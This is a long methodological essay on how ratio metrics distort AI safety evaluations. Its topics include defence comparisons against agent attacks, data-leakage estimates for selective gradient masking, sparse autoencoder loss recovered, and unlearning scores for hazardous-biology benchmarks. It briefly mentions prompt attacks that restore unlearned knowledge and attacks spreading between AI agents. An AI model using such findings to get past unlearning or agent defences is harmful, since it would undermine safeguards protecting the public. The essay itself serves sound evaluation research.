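Zeros were more common in the earliest experiments, so the small constant made the early effects look larger and the later decline steeper. Munday, who co-wrote some of the studies under review, also disputed which data belonged in the analysis. The constant's effect can be seen separately from that dispute, because on Munday's corrected data the decline became markedly flatter when zeros were replaced with 0.1 in percentages and 0.001 in proportions.

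### BARS-norm: a constant too small to help

A guard can also fail when the denominator is merely close to zero. Ahmad and Ahmed (2026), in *BARS*, found an example in network intrusion detection, where a classifier labels traffic as benign or as an attack. Their method, BARS, chooses which features the classifier will use. It scores each feature by adding up the distances between its average in benign traffic and its average in each type of attack. A variant, BARS-norm, divides each distance by the feature's standard deviation in benign traffic plus 0.000001. This is sensible because a shift matters more if the feature normally varies little.

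The table compares the two versions on three datasets, with 20 features selected. Recall is the share of attacks that the classifier detects, and the false alarm rate is the share of benign traffic that it flags.

| Dataset | Recall, BARS | Recall, BARS-norm | False alarms, BARS | False alarms, BARS-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.971 | 0.104 | 0.322 | 0.000 |
| CICIDS2017 | 0.901 | 0.700 | 0.026 | 0.014 |
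| CICDDoS2019 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.029 | 0.048 |

On UNSW-NB15, the classifier labelled almost everything as benign. A developer who reported only false alarms could have claimed a 100% reduction. On CICDDoS2019, recall hardly changed, so a test on that dataset alone would not have revealed the problem.

Ahmad and Ahmed attribute the collapse to features that barely vary in benign traffic. Dividing by their tiny spread gives them very high scores, even if they do little to identify attacks. Suppose one feature shifts by 0.3 during an attack and has a benign standard deviation of 0.1, while another shifts by only 0.001 and never varies in benign traffic. Their normalised scores are about 3 and 1,000, so the second feature is chosen first. The researchers had already removed features with very low variance, but they calculated variance over all traffic. A feature that varies during attacks could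 pass this filter and still be almost constant in benign traffic.

The explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constant. It tests one value of the constant against no normalisation, so some of the damage could come from dividing by the spread even where the spread is not tiny. A run with a constant of 0.01 or 0.1 would help separate the two effects, because the features are scaled from 0 to 1.

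### Alternatives for a zero baseline

The simplest alternative is to report the ratio as undefined. *HARP* (Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues, 2026) does this in a study of attacks on a financial system of seven AI agents. It measures how far an attack spreads by dividing the change in the behaviour of all participating agents by the change in the behaviour of the attacked agents, and it defines this ratio only when the attacked agents' behaviour changed. Anyone who uses such a rule should publish the number of undefined cases, since an average over 12 of 100 cases means something different from an average over 95.

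Researchers can instead exclude cases by a rule fixed before they see the results. *Hidden impacts of ocean warming and acidification on biological responses* leaves out experiments in which the treatment or control average is zero, because their log ratios can't be calculated. In safety tests, excluding zeros in the treated group would wrongly remove the defences that stopped every attack. A rule based only on the baseline avoids this, but it can still introduce bias if researchers use the same baseline run to select cases and to calculate the ratio. Suppose the true attack success rate is 5% in many categories, each tested with 100 attacks, and researchers keep those with at least five baseline successes. By chance, the measured baseline rates in the selected categories would average 6.5%. A defence that does nothing would then appear to remove 23% of successful attacks across those categories.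 Using a separate baseline run to select categories avoids this bias.

A difference needs no guard, but it no longer adjusts for the different rates at which models start.

Smoothing adds a small amount to the counts instead of to the denominator. It is common to add half a success and half a failure to each group. If no attack in 200 succeeds with or without the defence, both rates become 0.5/201 and the ratio is 1. The effect of the added half shrinks as the number of attacks grows, whereas a fixed epsilon stays the same size. The table shows the remaining share under each method, with 200 attacks per group.

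| Attack success | ε = 1e-8 | ε = 0.01 | Smoothed counts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 points |
| 0% to 1% | 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 5.00 | +1 point |
| 2% to 1% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.56 | −1 point |
| 80% to 40% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | −40 points |

Smoothing works badly when the groups have very different sizes. The smoothed ratio is 95 even when no attack succeeds in 20 attempts on the defended model or in 2,000 on the undefended one. The smoothed ratio of 5.00 in the table is only a guess, since the data put no upper limit on the true ratio. Choosing the smoothing constant means deciding how much a change from zero should count. *Logs with zeros?* (2022) makes that decision explicit in an analysis of bribes. It rescales the data so that the smallest non-zero bribe equals 1, then states how much a change from zero to that amount should count.

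### Scores that depend on the other methods tested

Rahman and colleagues also use an epsilon guard, in a formula that puts the speed of each defence on a scale from 0 to 1:

normalised latency = (latency − lowest latency) / (highest latency − lowest latency + ε)

This is called min-max normalisation. The fastest method scores 0 and the slowest scores almost exactly 1. The guard prevents division by zero if all methods are equally fast, but even a tiny difference in latency still spreads the scores across the whole scale. If two defences had latencies of 50.00 and 50.01, the first would score 0 and the second close to 1.

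The formula also makes each score depend on which other methods are in the comparison. The latencies below come from HARP's tests in which an attacker controls a single agent. The scores use a negligible ε, first leaving out ToolSafe, one of the defences tested, and then including it.

| Defence | Average latency | Score without ToolSafe | Score with ToolSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.64 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
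| React-sandwich | 48.72 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| LlamaFirewall | 61.07 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| ToolSafe | 72.63 | n/a | 1.00 |
| IntegrityGuard | 45.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Adding ToolSafe to the comparison nearly halves LlamaFirewall's latency score, although LlamaFirewall is exactly as slow as before. The ranking by latency stays the same, but a ranking that combines latency with other measures can change. Rahman and colleagues suggest choosing a defence by a weighted sum of attack success, latency and other drawbacks, where lower is better. Suppose a developer weights attack success at 0.7 and latency at 0.3, and ignores the rest. Attack success is 58.0% with no defence and 32.7% with LlamaFirewall. Without ToolSafe in the comparison, the totals are 0.46 for no defence and 0.53 for LlamaFirewall, so LlamaFirewall looks worse than no defence. With ToolSafe included, they are 0.44 and 0.40, so LlamaFirewall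 looks better. IntegrityGuard has the lowest total in both cases.

A fixed reference point prevents this. LlamaFirewall makes the system 26% slower than it is with no defence, whether or not anyone tests ToolSafe.

### Averaging ratios across categories

Suppose testers divide their attacks into two categories of equal size. A defence lowers attack success from 80% to 40% in one category, but raises it from 2% to 4% in the other. The remaining shares are 0.5 and 2. Four reasonable-looking summaries of these results disagree about whether the defence works:

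| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the ratios | (0.5 + 2) / 2 = 1.25 | 25% worse |
| Geometric mean of the ratios | √(0.5 × 2) = 1 | No change |
| Mean of the clamped reductions | (50% + 0%) / 2 | 25% better |
| Pooled rates | 22% / 41% = 0.54 | 46% better |

The mean of the ratios can make either model appear worse than the other, depending on which one is the denominator. If the testers divide the undefended rates by the defended ones instead, the ratios are 2 and 0.5 and their mean is again 1.25, so the undefended model now appears 25% worse. The geometric mean avoids this contradiction because inverting the ratios inverts the result, but it is zero if any ratio is zero.

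The pooled figure is the ratio of the mean rates. It equals an average of the two ratios weighted by their baselines, so the 80% category counts forty times as much as the 2% category. This is the right way to estimate how many successful attacks the defence would prevent if real attackers use the two categories equally. If more than about 95% of real attacks were in the 2% category, the defence would increase the total number of successful attacks. Pooling also hides the doubled rate in that category, which could matter more than everything else if the attacks there seek help with biological weapons.

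Sampling error affects the mean of the ratios most. With 200 attacks per category, the rise from 2% to 4% is from 4 successes to 8. The interval for that category's ratio, computed on the log scale, runs from 0.61 to 6.5, so the apparent worsening could be chance. In the mean, it still outweighs the far more certain improvement from 160 successes to 80.

The choice of average affects published results too. In HARP's tests of delayed and persistent attacks, the mean of the spread ratios from three scenarios is 1.60 with LlamaFirewall and 1.49 with no defence, which suggests that attacks spread further with the defence installed. Dividing the mean change across all agents by the mean change in the attacked agents instead gives 1.47 and 1.44, so most of the difference disappears. The difference came largely from one scenario, in which LlamaFirewall's ratio was 2.45 and its denominator was the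 smallest of the three.

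## Training experiments: two reference points against a calibration curve

A gap fraction gives a score's position between a baseline and a ceiling on a linear scale. Even with exact measurements and no clamping, it can mislead if the score doesn't change in proportion to the quantity researchers care about. This often happens in training experiments, where researchers want to know how much a model has learned from certain data but can only measure how well it performs.

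The usual measure of performance is loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that came next, so lower is better. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, would have a loss of 10.8. One that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69.

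Loss falls quickly at the start of training and slowly later. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) describes this as diminishing returns, because each added unit of data or compute (the amount of calculation used in training) lowers the loss by less than the one before. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that a fall from 10 to 9 takes far less data and compute than a fall from 3 to 2. Drawing a straight line between two losses counts these two falls as equal.

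### An invented example

Suppose a developer wants a model that knows English but no Spanish. Unnoticed, 144 million Spanish tokens get into the training data, and the developer uses some method to limit what the model learns from them. To judge the method, the developer also trains ordinary models on the same English text plus *n* tokens of Spanish, and finds that their loss on Spanish follows this invented formula:

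loss = 2 + 6(1 + *n*/100,000)^(−0.25)

The formula gives a loss of 8.00 with no Spanish and 2.97 with all 144 million tokens. The developer's own model has a loss of 5.32. The two-point method, which is the gap fraction, gives:

(8.00 − 5.32) / (8.00 − 2.97) = 0.53

By this method, 53% of the Spanish leaked. The other method is to use the formula as a calibration curve and look up the value of *n* that gives a loss of 5.32. The answer is 965,000 tokens, which is 0.67% of 144 million.

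| Spanish tokens | Share of 144 million | Loss | Share of the loss gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 8.00 | 0% |
| 100,000 | 0.07% | 7.05 | 19% |
| 965,000 | 0.67% | 5.32 | 53% |
| 10 million | 6.9% | 3.89 | 82% |
| 72 million | 50% | 3.16 | 96% |
| 144 million | 100% | 2.97 | 100% |

The 53% is the share of the possible improvement in predicting Spanish that the model has already gained. The 0.67% is the share of the Spanish data that an ordinary model would need to perform equally well. A developer who wants to know how well the method blocks data should use the second number. The first 1% of the data brings more than half of the improvement, so the 0.67% does not mean that the model knows almost no Spanish. Neither number is strictly a share of information, since the tokens are not equally informative.

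The two-point method is a calibration curve with only two reference models, joined by a straight line. Adding reference models close to the measured loss makes the approximation more accurate. A straight line between reference models at 500,000 and 1.5 million tokens would put the developer's model at 1.11 million tokens, or 0.77%. This is still slightly too high, because a straight line between two points on a curve of this shape always lies above the curve.

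A calibration curve in this section resembles the one a chemist makes by measuring samples of known concentration before testing an unknown one. The word "calibration" has two other meanings in machine learning. A model's probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, the events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Logit calibration adjusts the raw scores, called logits, that a model converts into probabilities.

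### Leakage in the gradient-masking experiment

The token counts in the invented example come from a real experiment. Shilov and colleagues developed Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), a training method for removing a subject from a model when some of the relevant text has escaped labelling. Each batch of training text produces a gradient, the set of small changes to the model's parameters that would improve its predictions of that text. SGTM reserves a small part of the network for the forget set and handles text according to its label:

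- For text labelled as forget data, it cancels the changes to all parameters outside the reserved part.
- For text labelled as retain data, it switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
- Unlabelled text trains the whole network as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. This should remove the forget set's content and leave most other knowledge in place.

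Shilov and colleagues needed a dataset in which they knew every true label, so that they could measure how much unlabelled forget data reaches the rest of the network. They used TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories in English, and had a language model translate all of it into Spanish. English was the retain set, with 466 million tokens, and Spanish was the forget set, with 718 million. In each layer of the largest model, which had 64 million parameters, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units for Spanish. They moved a chosen share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled data, as if a classifier had missed them.

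For the calibration curve, they trained standard models on all the English text plus increasing amounts of Spanish. Their formal definition of leakage compares an SGTM run with a standard run that uses the same retain data and reaches the same loss on Spanish:

leakage = forget tokens in the matching standard run / unlabelled forget tokens in the SGTM run

Finding a standard run with exactly the same loss would take too much computing, so the researchers interpolated linearly between the two reference models with the nearest losses. When 20% of the Spanish (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the SGTM model's loss matched that of a standard model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Dividing 965,000 by 144 million gives a leakage of 0.0067, or about 0.7%. For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 at all unlabelled shares up to 40%.

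One reason for the low leakage is that the reserved part also learns from unlabelled Spanish. After it had learned some Spanish from labelled stories, unlabelled Spanish stories produced much larger gradients there than English ones did. But in the rest of the network, Spanish text produced gradients almost as large as English text did. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size, so gradient size could not have replaced the calibration curve as a measure of leakage.

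The score also depends on which tokens count in the denominator. The model trained on all 718 million Spanish tokens, but the leakage formula divides by only the unlabelled ones. Dividing by all of them would give 0.13%. Excluding labelled tokens makes sense if labelled text can't affect the rest of the network, but in this experiment both languages updated the embeddings, the parameters that represent individual tokens. The numerator therefore includes any Spanish learned this way from stories whose tokens the denominator leaves out. If every Spanish story has a label, the denominator is zero and leakage is undefined.

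This problem would be larger in a later paper, *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026), which trains some models normally at first and applies SGTM only for the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of training steps. During the normal steps, labelled forget data changes every parameter, so leakage under the original definition could exceed 1 even if nothing leaked from unlabelled text in the later steps.

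Data filtering, which deletes the labelled forget data and trains normally on the rest, has a leakage of 1 by definition. Every token the filter misses has its full effect, so the matching standard run contains the same number of forget tokens. This is true however good the filter is. A filter that missed only 0.1% of the Spanish tokens would let in 718,000 and still score 1, while the SGTM run that scored 0.0067 matched a standard run with 965,000. Leakage compares the two methods fairly only when the same amount of text has escaped labelling.

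Shilov and colleagues also measured leakage in models with 8, 18 and 34 million parameters. Larger models leaked less at every unlabelled share, which suggests the method may work better at larger scales. But the larger models also trained on more text, and the 64 reserved hidden units made up a smaller share of each layer's units, falling from an eighth in the smallest model to 1/32 in the largest. Even the largest model is tiny by current standards, so the trend is weak evidence about deployed models.

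Uncalibrated logits also make the leakage estimates uncertain. Setting parameters to zero can leave a model assigning extremely low probabilities to some tokens, which raises its loss even if it has lost no knowledge. Shilov and colleagues corrected this for most of their results with logit calibration, which trains one extra number for each token in the vocabulary. To simplify comparison across model sizes, they skipped this step when measuring leakage. The SGTM models' losses on Spanish may therefore be too high, which would make leakage look too low. Reference models that had seen little Spanish may also have had inflated losses, so the net effect is unclear.

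### Converting loss into compute

The same approach works with compute on the horizontal axis. In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which deleted biology articles, and a strict one, which also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. For the calibration curve, they trained models of four sizes on the unfiltered text and fitted a formula in which loss is proportional to a negative power of compute. This gave the compute that an unfiltered model would need to match each treated model's loss:

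compute penalty = 1 − equivalent compute / compute of the full unfiltered run

This is a relative reduction in compute. They calculated it separately for three kinds of test article:

| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

A high penalty is desirable for biology and undesirable everywhere else. SGTM removed slightly more biology knowledge than the strict filter and did much less damage to related subjects. Its penalty on general knowledge was 5%, though the same paper reports 6% elsewhere. The negative penalties are real improvements. The filtered runs had as many training steps as the unfiltered one, so general articles replaced the deleted ones. An unfiltered model would need 15% more compute to match the strict filter's result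 on general knowledge. Clamping the penalties at zero would have hidden this advantage of filtering.

The differences in the first row are larger than they look. A 99% penalty leaves 1% of the compute and a 95% penalty leaves 5%, so the weakly filtered model matches an unfiltered run that used about five times as much compute as the one the SGTM model matches. However, the smallest reference model used about 1.8% as much compute as the largest, so 1% is below the measured range, and the 99% figure depends on the fitted formula holding for smaller models.

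The penalty also depends on whether researchers measure it before or after zeroing the reserved parameters. The SGTM model had never learned biology well, so its biology penalty was already 85% before zeroing, compared with 99% after. In a looser version of the method, the penalty was 30% before zeroing and 88% after. That version would suit a developer who wants to offer a knowledgeable model to approved users and a restricted one to everyone else.

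Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, use a similar curve but report a slowdown, the factor by which filtering raises the compute needed to reach a given loss. They tried to remove medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. For the largest model, deleting whole medical documents caused a slowdown of about 30 times, and replacing individual medical tokens with a placeholder caused a slowdown of more than 7,000 times. As compute penalties, these would be 96.7% and 99.99%. The two methods therefore differ by about three percentage points in compute penalty but by a factor of more than 200 in slowdown.

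The larger figure may also be an extrapolation. When developers increase training data in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. A model trained with 1/7,000 of the largest model's compute would therefore have about 22 million parameters, but Rathi and Radford say their models range from 61 million to 1.8 billion. They also list settings for a 13-million-parameter model, which is small enough to cover the larger figure if the curve includes it. Otherwise, the curve covers slowdowns only up to about 890 times.

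### Loss recovered in interpretability research

The two methods also disagree about how well researchers can explain a model's internal workings. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features chosen from a large learned set. Researchers test it by putting its reconstruction in place of the original activity and measuring how much the language model's loss rises. They often report the result as loss recovered:

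loss recovered = (zero-ablation loss − loss with the reconstruction) / (zero-ablation loss − original loss)

Loss recovered is a gap fraction. Its baseline is zero ablation, which replaces the activity with zeros, and its ceiling is the intact model. An autoencoder that always outputs zeros scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100% (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*).

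In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI showed how generous this baseline can be. They inserted an autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4, and it recovered 98.2% of the loss. But the resulting model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They explain that zeroing the activity at this point in the network does so much damage that even a very poor reconstruction gets a high score.

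Both results can be true, as an example with invented numbers shows. If the intact model had a loss of 2.0 and zero ablation raised it to 12.0, a score of 98.2% would mean a loss of 2.18. The rise of 0.18 is tiny next to the gap of 10, but the last tenfold increase in compute could easily have reduced the loss by the same amount. Gao and colleagues prefer the compute figure, which is more informative about how much performance the model loses when it runs with the autoencoder. But the figure doesn't mean that the autoencoder captures only 10% of what GPT-4 computes, because small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute on the flat part of the curve.

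Researchers still use the zero-ablation score, which is one of the measures in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), now the standard benchmark for sparse autoencoders. *SAEBench* calls the trade-off between reconstruction quality and the number of active features "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an autoencoder. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports that autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens recovered nearly as much loss as versions trained on 500 million. But in one setting, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens closely matched features learned from 500 million, compared with 29% of those learned from 50 million. A high score therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found a stable set of features.

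Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, divides one loss-recovered score by another. The paper's compressed autoencoder stores 293 times fewer learned decoder values than a standard one and keeps 84% of the standard one's score. If the standard autoencoder recovered 98% of the loss, the compressed one would recover 82%, and the unrecovered share would be nine times as large, at 18% instead of 2%.

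Other papers avoid the baseline by reporting the rise in loss directly. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) uses this rise as its main performance measure, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it to report the effect of removing individual features. A weak baseline can't inflate the raw rise, but readers need to know the model's scaling curve to judge whether a rise of 0.18 is large.

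### Weaknesses of calibration curves

Where a calibration curve is nearly flat, a small error in loss becomes a large error in data. On the invented Spanish curve, a loss of 5.32 ± 0.05 corresponds to between 903,000 and 1.03 million tokens, or leakage of 0.63% to 0.72%. At 72 million tokens, the same error gives a range of 61 to 86 million, or 42% to 60%. In both cases, the gap fraction changes by only one percentage point in either direction. Real curves can be even flatter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites an early estimate that loss is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.095. Under that estimate, a model whose measured loss is 1% too high would appear to have learned from about 10% less data than it did.

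Errors in the reference models carry over to every score read from the curve. Repeating a few reference runs with different random starting points would show how large these errors are.

Some losses have no equivalent on the curve. A model damaged by unlearning might have a loss of 8.1 on Spanish, above the 8.00 of a model that has seen no Spanish. Solving the invented formula for *n* then gives −6,400 tokens, which is a useful warning but not a meaningful amount of data. The invented loss also can never fall below 2. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes a similar floor, which no amount of data or compute can get below, in a widely used formula for real models. A treated model with a loss below the fitted floor has no equivalent amount of data.

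The choice of formula matters most near these limits. The simple power law that Shilov and colleagues fitted to compute has no floor, and its predicted loss becomes infinite as compute approaches zero. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a formula that stays between a floor and the loss of an uninformed model. Two formulas can fit the same reference models equally well and still give different answers for a heavily filtered model, whose loss is often outside the range of those models. Drawing straight lines between neighbouring reference models avoids choosing a formula but gives no answer outside that range.

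A curve also applies only to the training recipe that produced it. Larger models reach a given loss with fewer tokens, as *Agentic Large Language Models* notes, so a curve from an 8-million-parameter model would give the wrong equivalent for a 64-million-parameter one. Repetition also changes the value of a token. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* describes formulas that replace the raw token count with a smaller amount of "effective data" when a model sees the same text several times. Token counts vary by language too. The Spanish stories take up 54% more tokens than the English originals because GPT-2's tokenizer was designed mainly for English. This difference cancels out in the leakage ratio, where both counts are in Spanish, but not in a comparison of token counts between languages.

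Calibration curves take a lot of compute. In the Wikipedia experiment, the three smaller reference models together took about a third as much compute as the largest one. A curve for leakage takes more, because every reference model must be full-sized and train on the whole retain set. In the TinyStories experiment, even a run with no Spanish would use about 40% of the tokens in the full bilingual dataset. If the forget set were a tiny part of the training data, as dangerous material usually is, each point on the curve would take almost as much compute as training the model again. Large developers may already have a series of smaller models from planning their main training run, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, but outside researchers usually don't.

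Finally, two models with the same loss can have different abilities. One might predict common Spanish words well and know no grammar, while the other is mediocre at both. Shilov and colleagues partly checked for this by plotting the loss on each biology token. SGTM had raised the loss across many tokens, so a few extreme values did not explain the high average. But their models were too small for meaningful results on tests of dangerous knowledge, and they acknowledge that loss may not reflect performance on real tasks.

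Rathi and Radford tested this in their largest models. They note that loss is a somewhat biased measure of token filtering, since the method directly prevents the model from learning to predict medical tokens. The document-filtered and token-filtered models both scored close to chance on two multiple-choice medical exams, even though their slowdowns were very different, at about 30 times and more than 7,000 times respectively. Answers to open questions distinguished the models better. A model trained with one form of token filtering blamed botulism on bullying, peer pressure and social media, while the document-filtered model correctly mentioned contaminated food but named the wrong bacteria.

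Ranking two models by loss can even put them in the wrong order for safety. Rathi and Radford also treated an unfiltered model with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal representations of a subject. Its loss on medical text was about three times that of the model trained with token removal, so a calibration curve would indicate that it had less medical knowledge. But it relearned medicine from about a thirteenth as many tokens as the token-removal model needed.

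## Unlearning experiments: what percentage of a capability was removed

A calibration curve needs many extra training runs, so most unlearning studies just report how far the model's accuracy fell after unlearning, often on multiple-choice questions. To turn that fall into a percentage of the capability removed, researchers also need a ceiling, which here is the score that would count as complete removal.

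### One result, three percentages

Suppose a model answers 65% of four-choice questions about dangerous biology correctly, and 30% after unlearning. Random guessing would score 25%. A model trained from scratch without the biology data scores 35%, because its general knowledge lets it rule out some wrong options. The share removed is the 35-point drop in accuracy divided by the distance from 65% to the score that counts as complete removal.

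| Ceiling | Calculation | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| A score of zero | 35 / (65 − 0) | 54% |
| Random guessing (25%) | 35 / (65 − 25) | 88% |
| A model that never saw the data (35%) | 35 / (65 − 35) | 117% |

A simple account of guessing explains the second row. If a model can answer a share *q* of the questions without guessing and guesses the rest, its accuracy is *q* + (1 − *q*)/4. An accuracy of 65% then corresponds to a *q* of 53%, and 30% to a *q* of 7%, so *q* has fallen by 88%. The 54% is lower because it includes lucky guesses in the remaining capability.

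By the same formula, the model that never saw the data scores 13%. The biology data accounts for only 40 of the original 53 points, and unlearning removed 47, which is more than 100% of that contribution. A result above 100% means the treated model now does worse than one that never saw the data, and capping the result at 100% would hide this.

A developer worried about misuse wants to know what the model can still answer, so chance is the natural ceiling. For a request to delete someone's data, the better ceiling is the retrained model, which shows how the system would perform without that data. This ceiling also gives the smallest denominator, so errors change the percentage more. If the retrained model had scored 33% or 37%, the share removed would have been 109% or 125%.

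*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) reports a similar case. It tested the model Zephyr-7B on WMDP-bio, a set of four-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. Accuracy fell from 66.5% to about 30% after unlearning with either RMU or another method, ELM. The share removed is 55% if complete removal means 0% accuracy, and 88% if it means the 25% expected from guessing. A third percentage, using a model trained without the hazardous data as the baseline, would require retraining Zephyr-7B, which developers use unlearning to avoid. Although the two methods produced similar scores, adding Hindi filler text to the questions restored some of the ELM model's accuracy but hardly changed the RMU model's.

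### Scores below chance

With 1,000 questions, a guesser's score has a standard error of 1.4 points, so luck rarely explains a score below about 22%. Much lower scores are common when models have to write out their answers. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as correct only if it matches the right option exactly. It also records how often the model gives any of the listed options (validity). The last column divides the share of correct answers by validity.

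| System | Correct on WMDP-bio | Valid answers | Correct among valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr-7B | 62.45% | 97.25% | 64% |
| NPO | 0.86% | 4.01% | 21% |
| RMU | 1.89% | 7.46% | 25% |
| CURE | 0.08% | 97.41% | 0.1% |

With 25% as the floor, all three methods removed more than 160% of the capability. But that floor assumes the model always chooses a valid option, and the models treated with RMU and NPO (negative preference optimisation, which makes the forget set's answers less likely) rarely did. When they did, they were about as accurate as random guessing. A fairer floor would be a quarter of the share of questions on which the model chose a valid option, which is 1.0% for NPO and 1.9% for RMU. Both models scored close to that.

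Kim and colleagues' system, CURE, almost always gave a valid answer but almost never the right one. Ignorance can't explain this result, because a system has to identify the right answer to avoid it so reliably. CURE leaves the original model unchanged and adds a corrector, which looks up the forbidden facts and rewrites any answer that reveals them. The knowledge therefore remains in the model, and the score measures only what users see.

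A score at chance can also come from a damaged model. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan et al., 2025) scored an NPO model on WMDP-bio by comparing the probabilities it gave to the letters A to D, which rules out invalid answers. The model scored 26%, almost exactly the 25% expected from guessing. But given a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", it chose that option more than 90% of the time, and it wrote gibberish when given no options.

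### Retrained models answer some of the questions

The TOFU benchmark makes it practical to retrain a reference model. It contains questions and answers about 200 invented authors, so no model can have learned about them before the experiment. Researchers fine-tune (further train) one model on all the authors and another on only those in the retain set. The second model has never seen the remaining authors, who make up the forget set, so one might expect it to fail every question about them.

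A model retrained without the forget set can still give answers that match information in it. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each answer revealed target information that the question alone did not give away. On 400 questions about the forget set, the original model revealed such information in 98.25% of its answers and the retrained model in 23.75%. For example, when asked what inspiration an author drew from the city of Baku, the retrained model mentioned the city's rich history and diverse culture, much as the correct answer does. The invented biographies follow common patterns, which a model can learn from the other authors' biographies.

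Complete forgetting on this test therefore means a disclosure rate of about 24%, not zero. The choice between zero and the retrained model's rate matters even more for indirect questions, which leave out the author's name. On these questions, the original model disclosed information in 15.60% of answers and the retrained model in 3.60%. The table gives each method's disclosure rate, followed by the share of disclosure removed, calculated first with zero as complete removal and then with the retrained model's rate.

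| Method | Direct questions | Share removed | Indirect questions | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 4.00% | 96% or 127% | 14.55% | 7% or 9% |
| NPO | 8.50% | 91% or 120% | 3.15% | 80% or 104% |
| CURE | 2.25% | 98% or 129% | 4.80% | 69% or 90% |

On indirect questions, CURE stops 69% of disclosures, which is 90% of the excess over a model that never saw the data. RMU appears thorough on direct questions but has almost no effect on indirect ones by either measure.

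Kim and colleagues still aim for zero, because their goal is to keep the information out of responses. That is reasonable for an output filter, where it doesn't matter whether the model remembered a fact or guessed it, but it is a different goal from making a model behave as if it had never seen the data.

Other papers describe the goal as matching a retrained model but use zero as the target. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (Yan, Liu and Jiang, 2025) defines unlearning effectiveness as one minus accuracy. The "forget efficacy" score in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines several such terms, including one minus the probability of the correct answer. A retrained model can't get full marks if it gives the correct answer any probability, but a ruined model can score well. When the task was to forget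 5% of the TOFU authors, one method scored 77.2 for forget efficacy, close to the best score of 77.8, even though its score for general usefulness fell to zero. Zare Zade and colleagues report both scores, so readers can see the damage.

### PrivLeak: distance from a retrained model

For privacy, it matters whether anyone can tell that a text was in the training data. A membership inference attack tries to work this out, typically from how easily the model predicts the text. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, built a benchmark around news articles and the Harry Potter books, and included a privacy score called PrivLeak:

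PrivLeak = (*U* − *R*) / *R*

Here *U* and *R* are the attack's AUC (area under the curve) on the unlearned and the retrained model. Under MUSE's sign convention, the AUC is the probability that a random text from the forget set is harder for the model to predict than a random text it never saw. The AUC is near 0 for a model that has memorised the forget set and about 0.5 for a model that never saw it. It approaches 1 if unlearning has made the forget set abnormally hard to predict.

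If *R* is 0.5, PrivLeak ranges from −100% for extreme under-unlearning to +100% for extreme over-unlearning. At either extreme, an attacker can tell which texts were in the training data, so the best score is 0. Of the eight methods Lee and colleagues tested, most reduced word-for-word copying to some degree, but only one avoided severe privacy leakage.

PrivLeak is a relative difference from the target and doesn't use the original model's score. If the AUC is 0.02 for the original model, 0.40 after unlearning and 0.50 after retraining, PrivLeak is −20%, while the gap fraction is 79%. The PrivLeak figure does not mean that 20% of the private information remained.

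Lee and colleagues compare with *R* instead of a fixed 0.5 because the forget set may be naturally easier or harder to predict than the unseen texts. But dividing by *R* also makes the highest possible score depend on *R*. It is 150% when *R* is 0.4 and 67% when *R* is 0.6, while the lowest is always −100%. *GROM* (2026) reports scores above 100% for two older methods on the news articles, which is possible only if *R* is below 0.5. PrivLeak also has a complement effect. AUCs of 0.4 for the retrained model and 0.2 for the unlearned one give −50%, but reversing the attack's score changes the AUCs to 0.6 and 0.8, which give +33%.

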